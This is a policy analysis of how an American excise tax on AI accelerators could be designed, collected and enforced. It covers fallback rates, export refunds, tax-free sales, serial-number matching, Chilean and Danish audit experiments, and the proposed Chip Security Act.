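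Two environmental excises offer ways to tax a component without relying on its price. In 1990, the United States began taxing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Foreign factories could use the same chemicals untaxed, so Congress also taxed imported products made with them. The importer reports this tax to the IRS, normally after it first sells or uses the product, and can calculate it in three ways:

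- **Exact method.** The importer obtains reliable information from the manufacturer about how much of each chemical the factory used.
- **Table method.** The importer uses a standard weight from a government table.
- **Value method.** If the importer does not use the exact method and the table gives no weight, the tax is 1% of the product's value.

The table included computers because factories cleaned circuit boards with a chemical called CFC-113. It assigned about 27.7 pounds of it to a processing unit worth more than $100,000 and half a pound to one worth less. At the original tax rate, the importer owed about $30 on the first and 55 cents on the second. The amounts were tiny, but an importer whose unit was worth just over $100,000 could cut its tax by 98% by declaring a slightly lower value.

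The Superfund tax on imported substances works similarly. It helps pay for toxic waste cleanup, and Congress revived it in 2021, effective July 2022. An importer of a listed substance owes the tax that an American producer would have paid on the chemicals needed to make it. The Treasury can set a standard rate based on the most common production method. If the importer provides no information and no standard rate exists, the tax is 10% of the substance's value.

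The table applies these methods to a server with eight accelerators and two other machines. The tax is $3,000 per accelerator.

| Method | Server with 8 accelerators, worth $276,000 | Rack with 72 accelerators, worth $2,484,000 | Storage server with 1 accelerator, worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | $24,000 | $216,000 | $3,000 |
| Table that assumes 8 accelerators per machine | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
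| Fallback of 1% of value | $2,760 | $24,840 | $1,000 |
| Fallback of 10% of value | $27,600 | $248,400 | $10,000 |
| 25% of value, as in the January tariff | $69,000 | $621,000 | $25,000 |

The 1% fallback would reward importers for not telling customs how many accelerators a server contains. The importer of the first server would save $21,240 by withholding the number. With the 10% fallback, it would save $3,600 by reporting it.

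A crude table would also lose the government money if importers could choose between it and an exact count. The storage server's importer would use the exact count, while the rack's importer would use the table and save $192,000. To prevent this, the government could list the maximum number of accelerators each server model can hold, and let importers pay less if they proved that some slots were empty. There are far fewer AI server models than products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, although officials would have to update the list as new designs appeared.

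Trade law limits how high the fallback can be. In 1987, a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade accepted the Superfund tax on imported substances in principle, because it matched the tax on American chemicals. The panel was more critical of the fallback rate, then 5% of the product's value, because the rate did not depend on the amount of taxed chemicals in the product. The panel noted that the Treasury could avoid this problem by using standard rates. A fallback based on a server's accelerator slots would fit that reasoning better than a percentage of the server's value.

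An excise is easier to justify under the same rules than a tariff. The United States has promised its trading partners duty-free treatment for computers and semiconductors under the Information Technology Agreement, so it has to justify a tariff on them with a national security exception that other countries may dispute. It can charge an excise at the border as long as it taxes American-made accelerators by the same amount. That would also cover chips made and packaged in Arizona, which a tax on imports alone would miss.

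## How would exports, transfers between firms and cross-checks be handled?

An accelerator can cross three borders before anyone uses it, and several firms may own or handle it along the way. If Congress taxed accelerators for use in the United States, it would have to make sure each one was taxed exactly once, whatever its route.

### From Arizona to Texas by way of Taiwan and Mexico

According to heise online, TSMC already makes chips for Nvidia in Arizona and works with Amkor there to join GPUs to their memory. However, Amkor announced in October 2025 that its own Arizona plant would not start production until early 2028. Most dies made in Arizona therefore probably still go to Taiwan for packaging in late 2026.

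Suppose TSMC makes a wafer in Arizona for an American designer, which owns the wafer once it is delivered. The designer sends it to a packager in Taiwan and sells the finished accelerators to a server builder in Mexico. A cloud company buys a server from the builder, imports it and installs it in Texas. The tax is $3,000 per accelerator. The table shows what happens to one accelerator if Congress taxes the designer, the packager or the importer.

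| Step | Designer pays | Packager pays | Importer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer leaves Arizona | No tax | No tax | No tax |
| Accelerator passes its test in Taiwan | No tax | Tax arises but is suspended | No tax |
| Designer sells the accelerator, which leaves for Mexico | Designer owes $3,000 | Packager owes $3,000 | No tax |
| Server enters Texas | $3,000 charge, cancelled by a credit | $3,000 charge, cancelled by a credit | Importer owes $3,000 |
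| Cloud company installs the server | No tax | No tax | No tax |

No tax is due when the wafer leaves Arizona, because no accelerator exists yet. If Congress taxed dies at the foundry instead, it would have to refund the tax when the wafer left for Taiwan and charge it again when the server arrived in Texas.

The designer or packager owes tax on the shipment to Mexico only if the builder has said that the server is going to the United States. If the builder says the server will stay in Mexico, nobody pays at that point. If the server then enters Texas anyway, customs finds that the accelerator's serial number is not on the list of taxed units and charges the importer $3,000. Without this charge, a false statement by the builder would be enough to avoid the tax.

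Suspending the tax at the packager would also avoid many refunds. Suppose packagers finish one million accelerators a year and ship 600,000 of them to American customers. If packagers paid the tax on every unit that passed its test, the Treasury would collect $3 billion and then refund $1.2 billion. If they paid only on those 600,000, and 5% of them were later exported unused, refunds would fall to $90 million.

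### If the server goes on to Europe

Suppose the server in Mexico contains eight accelerators and ends up in Germany. The tax on it would be $24,000. How much of that the Treasury keeps depends on whether the server enters the American market first and whether anyone uses it there.

| Route | Designer pays | Packager pays | Importer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico to Germany, never entering the American market | No tax | No tax | No tax |
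| Enters Texas, then leaves unused | $24,000 refund | $24,000 refund | $23,760 refund |
| Leaves after two years in a Texas data centre | No refund | No refund | No refund |

On the first route, the server can pass through an American port without tax, because customs lets goods travel under bond to another country. On the second route, an importer that had paid the tax at the border would get 99% of it back through drawback. If the designer had paid, existing excise law would let either the designer or the exporter claim a refund, but the exporter could claim only if the designer gave up its own claim. Congress would need to pass a similar rule for packagers. Otherwise, a packager in Taiwan would have to apply for a refund on a server it had never handled.

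The law should follow the third row. Drawback for unused goods already excludes machines that have been used in a data centre, and Congress should write the same limit into the excise. If Congress allowed refunds on used accelerators, a company could run them in Texas until they were nearly worthless, then export them and recover the full $3,000 on each.

### Tax-free sales, registration and refunds

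Section 4221 of the tax code lets a manufacturer sell a taxable product tax-free if the buyer will export it or use it to make another taxable product. The firms normally have to register with the IRS first, using Form 637. Section 6416 allows a credit or refund if someone has already paid the tax on an exempt use. These rules could help keep an accelerator from being taxed twice, but they also give firms a chance to make false claims.

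| Rule | Proper use | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-free sale for further manufacture | A buyer builds the chip into another taxable product and pays tax on that product | The buyer resells the chip and disappears |
| Tax-free sale for export | An accelerator packaged in Arizona goes to a data centre in Japan | The accelerator returns to Texas inside a server |
| Registration | The IRS checks firms before they buy tax-free | A shell company registers and trades untaxed chips |
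| Refund | A taxed server leaves the country unused | Two firms claim the tax on the same server |

The rule on further manufacture would seldom apply to accelerators, because the buyer's product must itself be taxable and servers would not be. Where it does apply, the buyer is treated as the manufacturer, according to Counsel Stack's *Special rules relating to further manufacture*. The seller must tell the buyer that the goods are tax-free, for example with a code on the invoice, so that the buyer can pay the tax if it diverts them to a taxable use (regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile).

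Under this rule, the Treasury could lose revenue when the buyer is dishonest. A shell company could keep the tax on its resales, as burn companies did in the gasoline frauds, and the designer would owe nothing if it had accepted the buyer's certificate in good faith. Congress could leave this exemption out, since it plans no server tax for the exemption to coordinate with.

The seller bears more of the risk on exports, because it must obtain proof of export within six months or pay the tax itself. If it sells to an intermediary, the buyer must provide a statement identifying evidence that the goods left before anyone used them, made them into something else or resold them for use in the United States, according to the regulation in the eCFR. An accelerator that a Houston factory built into a server before export would therefore fail the test. Congress already lets manufacturers sell tyres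 tax-free for use on vehicles that will be exported, and it could do the same for accelerators in exported servers.

Proof of export does not show where the chip ends up. If a designer sold Arizona-packaged accelerators to a Mexican server builder, the shipping papers could be genuine even though the servers were coming back to Texas. The statute should say that the importer must pay the tax on the accelerators inside when the servers return, because the server itself would not be a taxable product.

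Registration lets the IRS turn away firms with no real business, but the companies in the gasoline daisy chains were registered. According to govinfo's notes on section 4222, the Treasury could waive registration by regulation only for exports until Congress removed that limit in 1997. Congress could rule out waivers for chips, because few firms would have a good reason to buy them untaxed.

Section 4221 also exempts products that state governments and nonprofit schools buy for their own use. A university could buy accelerators tax-free and then rent them to a company. Congress did not extend these exemptions to the medical device tax, and could leave them out of an accelerator tax too.

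A company seeking a refund generally has to show that it bore the tax, has repaid its customer or has the customer's consent. If a designer had added $24,000 of tax to the price of eight accelerators, it could not keep a refund of that amount without the customer's agreement. This rule protects the customer, but the designer and the importer could still both claim refunds for the same server, one from the IRS and the other from customs. Both agencies should check the serial numbers against a single record of refunds before paying.

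### Evidence from Chile and Denmark

Firms that do not pay the tax could still report information about it. If the designer paid, for example, the foundry, packager and importer could supply records that the IRS used to check the designer's return. The government would then have several sources of information instead of one.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studies Chile's value-added tax, under which each firm pays tax on its sales but deducts what it spends on inputs. A firm therefore wants a receipt when it buys inputs, and that receipt records the supplier's sale. Consumers cannot deduct their purchases, so they don't have this reason to ask for a receipt.

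Pomeranz worked with the Chilean tax authority to send letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning that they could face an audit if officials found irregularities. About 306,600 firms received no letter. The median tax payment rose by about 12% at first, but the effect faded over 15 months. Two other letters, one about tax morale and one about the authority's website, had no comparable effect.

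The warning made firms that sold to both businesses and consumers 1.33 percentage points more likely to report higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other businesses, the increase was 0.12 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that firms had been hiding fewer of their sales to businesses, which recorded the purchases, so there was less evasion for the warning to correct.

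Pomeranz also ran an experiment with 5,600 very small firms that the authority suspected of evasion. Half, chosen at random, learned in advance that they would be audited. The warned firms' suppliers became 4.28 percentage points more likely to increase their tax payments from the year before, while their customers showed no clear change. Officials audited only 27% of firms, partly because an earthquake interrupted the work, and could identify trading partners only for those firms. But the result fits how the tax works, since a firm that expects an audit will insist on receipts from its suppliers.

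*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authority randomly chose half of a sample of over 40,000 people for a thorough audit. Employers, banks and others had already reported about 95% of Danish income to the government. People hid less than 1% of that income, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Letters threatening an audit the next year led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but not more of the income that others had reported.

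The Danish figures are strong evidence that people rarely hide income that someone else has already reported to the tax authority. They do not measure exactly what would happen if a government began collecting reports on a new kind of income, because the income that people report themselves differs in other ways too, with much of it coming from small businesses.

Unlike a firm under Chile's tax, the buyer of an accelerator could not deduct its cost from a tax bill, so it might willingly help the seller hide the sale. The charge on importers of untaxed accelerators would give them a reason to refuse. An importer would want a taxed serial number from its supplier to avoid the charge, much as a Chilean firm wants a receipt to claim its deduction.

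The suspected evaders in Pomeranz's experiment were already subject to a value-added tax before it began, but many apparently thought that no one would compare the receipts. Chip reports would likewise be of little use if the IRS didn't investigate mismatches.

### Matching serial numbers

The IRS could compare records from four stages. The foundry would report how many working dies it delivered for each design. The packager would report how many it used and list the serial numbers of the accelerators that passed testing. The designer would list each unit's buyer and destination, and importers would give customs the serial numbers of the accelerators in each server.

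Suppose these reports cover one accelerator model with two dies in each package, and all the units bound for the United States have arrived.

| Report | Figures | How the IRS checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 250,000 working dies delivered | Packager used 240,000 and holds 10,000 |
| Packager | 96,000 accelerators passed and 24,000 failed | Designer received 96,000 |
| Designer | 60,000 sold for American use, 30,000 sold for use abroad and 6,000 in stock | Tax return shows $180 million for the 60,000 |
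| Customs | 60,500 accelerators imported | Only 60,000 appear on the designer's list for American use |

The serial numbers show that the designer had listed the other 500 accelerators for Malaysia. Customs would charge their importers $1.5 million, and the IRS would ask the designer who had supplied the false destination. Comparing only the totals might not reveal the problem. If 500 other accelerators on the American list had gone to Japan, the totals would match even though 500 units in Texas were untaxed.

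Matching would also expose copied serial numbers. A smuggler who gave an untaxed accelerator the serial number of a taxed one would create two entries with the same number. Software could flag the second entry, and an inspector could then examine both machines.

The reports are weaker evidence of how many accelerators failed their tests. If 24,000 units failed and the packager reported 30,000, its pass rate would appear to be 75% instead of 80%, which is plausible for a new product. It could hide 6,000 working accelerators this way and avoid $18 million in tax if they all went to American buyers. Officials could not detect this from the foundry's die count, because hidden accelerators and scrapped ones use the same number of dies. They would need to see the failed packages or find the hidden accelerators at the border or in a data centre.

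Matching also fails when every firm in a chain agrees to report the same false figures. A packager that depends on one designer might omit accelerators at that designer's request, and the importer might leave the same ones out of its declaration. Inspections at data centres would provide a check independent of these companies' paperwork. The IRS could also inspect the packaging plant if the chips were packaged in the United States.

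American designers could write reporting requirements into their contracts with foreign suppliers. Foundries already send the Commerce Department reports on some chip customers, so the task should not be entirely new to them. But Congress should not make firms wait for perfect records. If one digit in a serial number were wrong, for example, customs could release the server under bond and give the importer 30 days to correct the number.

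### Joint liability and bonds

The IRS can determine how much tax is due from a matched report, but it still cannot collect from a company with no money. Under joint and several liability, the IRS could collect the full amount from any of the liable firms, but only once. The designer might normally pay the tax, with the importer liable if the designer defaulted.

Suppose a start-up sells 2,000 accelerators, owes $6 million in tax and goes bankrupt. A bond covers $2 million, so the IRS collects the other $4 million from the importers. An importer that had already paid the start-up a price that included the tax would in effect pay it twice. To protect honest buyers, the IRS could run a website where importers entered an accelerator's serial number to check whether its tax was paid or covered by a bond. If the website confirmed either, the importer would no longer be liable.

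Importers would then avoid designers that had neither paid nor posted a bond, which would help the IRS find companies that had failed to register. The rule could put legitimate start-ups at a disadvantage, because customers would trust a large designer without a bond. Congress could limit that disadvantage by letting small designers pay the tax before each shipment.

A bond for a whole quarter's tax makes little sense for the largest companies. At a 10% tax rate, Nvidia would have needed an $8.9 billion bond for the quarter to July 2026. If an insurer charged 1% a year, Nvidia would pay $89 million annually to protect the Treasury from a very unlikely default. Congress could exempt designers with enough American assets and require bonds from the others.

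### Would chip tracking laws supply the records?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires accelerators to report their location. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies from diverting chips to China. The Senate version introduced in 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips.

Later versions of the measure allow more time and more methods. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would add the measure to the annual defence bill and give the department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a signal used to estimate the chip's location, a periodic audit, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for.

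The department could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require information from companies that design, make, sell or ship the chips. But these requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so the record would omit almost every accelerator on which an American tax was due.

Location data could still help the IRS check claims that chips had gone abroad. If a designer reported selling 30,000 accelerators for foreign use and the department could account for only 29,500, the IRS would know which 500 to look for. Those chips might be in the United States, where someone would owe tax on them, or in China, in violation of export controls. Location data alone would not prove either, because a chip might also be unaccounted for after breaking, losing its connection or changing owners.

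The House advanced its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In October, Cooper and Burke compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiators were still discussing the chip measure in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December, as reported in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

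Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott then endorsed the measure on 3 December as part of a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes an advocate of AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%, but it does not give separate odds for location tracking. Even if Congress passed Huizenga's text in December, the final rule might not arrive until late 2027.

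The records would be less useful for tax if companies could predict the audits. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move chips before inspectors arrived. The same tactic would work against a tax inspector. Short-notice visits would be better, especially where a company had reported exporting many accelerators but could not show where they had gone.

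### Privacy, security and cost

Chip companies object to tracking partly because they doubt it will work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who sponsored the tracking bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment, so Foster's account is useful but incomplete evidence.

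The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. To limit this risk, Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to chips or features that would meaningfully weaken their security. A tax would require less than the tracking law, because firms could read a serial number at the factory, the border and the data centre without making the chip send its location over the internet.

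A database of serial numbers would still contain valuable secrets. A competitor could use it to work out how many accelerators Google was installing, and a foreign government could learn where they were. Importers should therefore see only whether tax on a unit was paid, not who bought it or what else the buyer ordered. The IRS could keep the full list and limit access to staff who needed it.

Tax law restricts what the IRS can share with other agencies, so Congress would have to authorise any exchange with the Commerce Department, and could limit it to serial numbers that appeared in the wrong country. Huizenga's amendment would apply the confidentiality rules in export control law to the department's own records. These rules would reduce misuse but would not protect the data from a successful hacker.

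Reporting would probably cost little compared with the tax. If it cost all the firms together $10 per accelerator, reporting one million units would cost $10 million, or about 0.33% of $3 billion in tax. Matching would raise more than that if it cut the share of tax that goes uncollected by 0.4 percentage points. Small firms would pay more than $10 per unit if they had to buy software, so the IRS could let them enter a few serial numbers on a free website.
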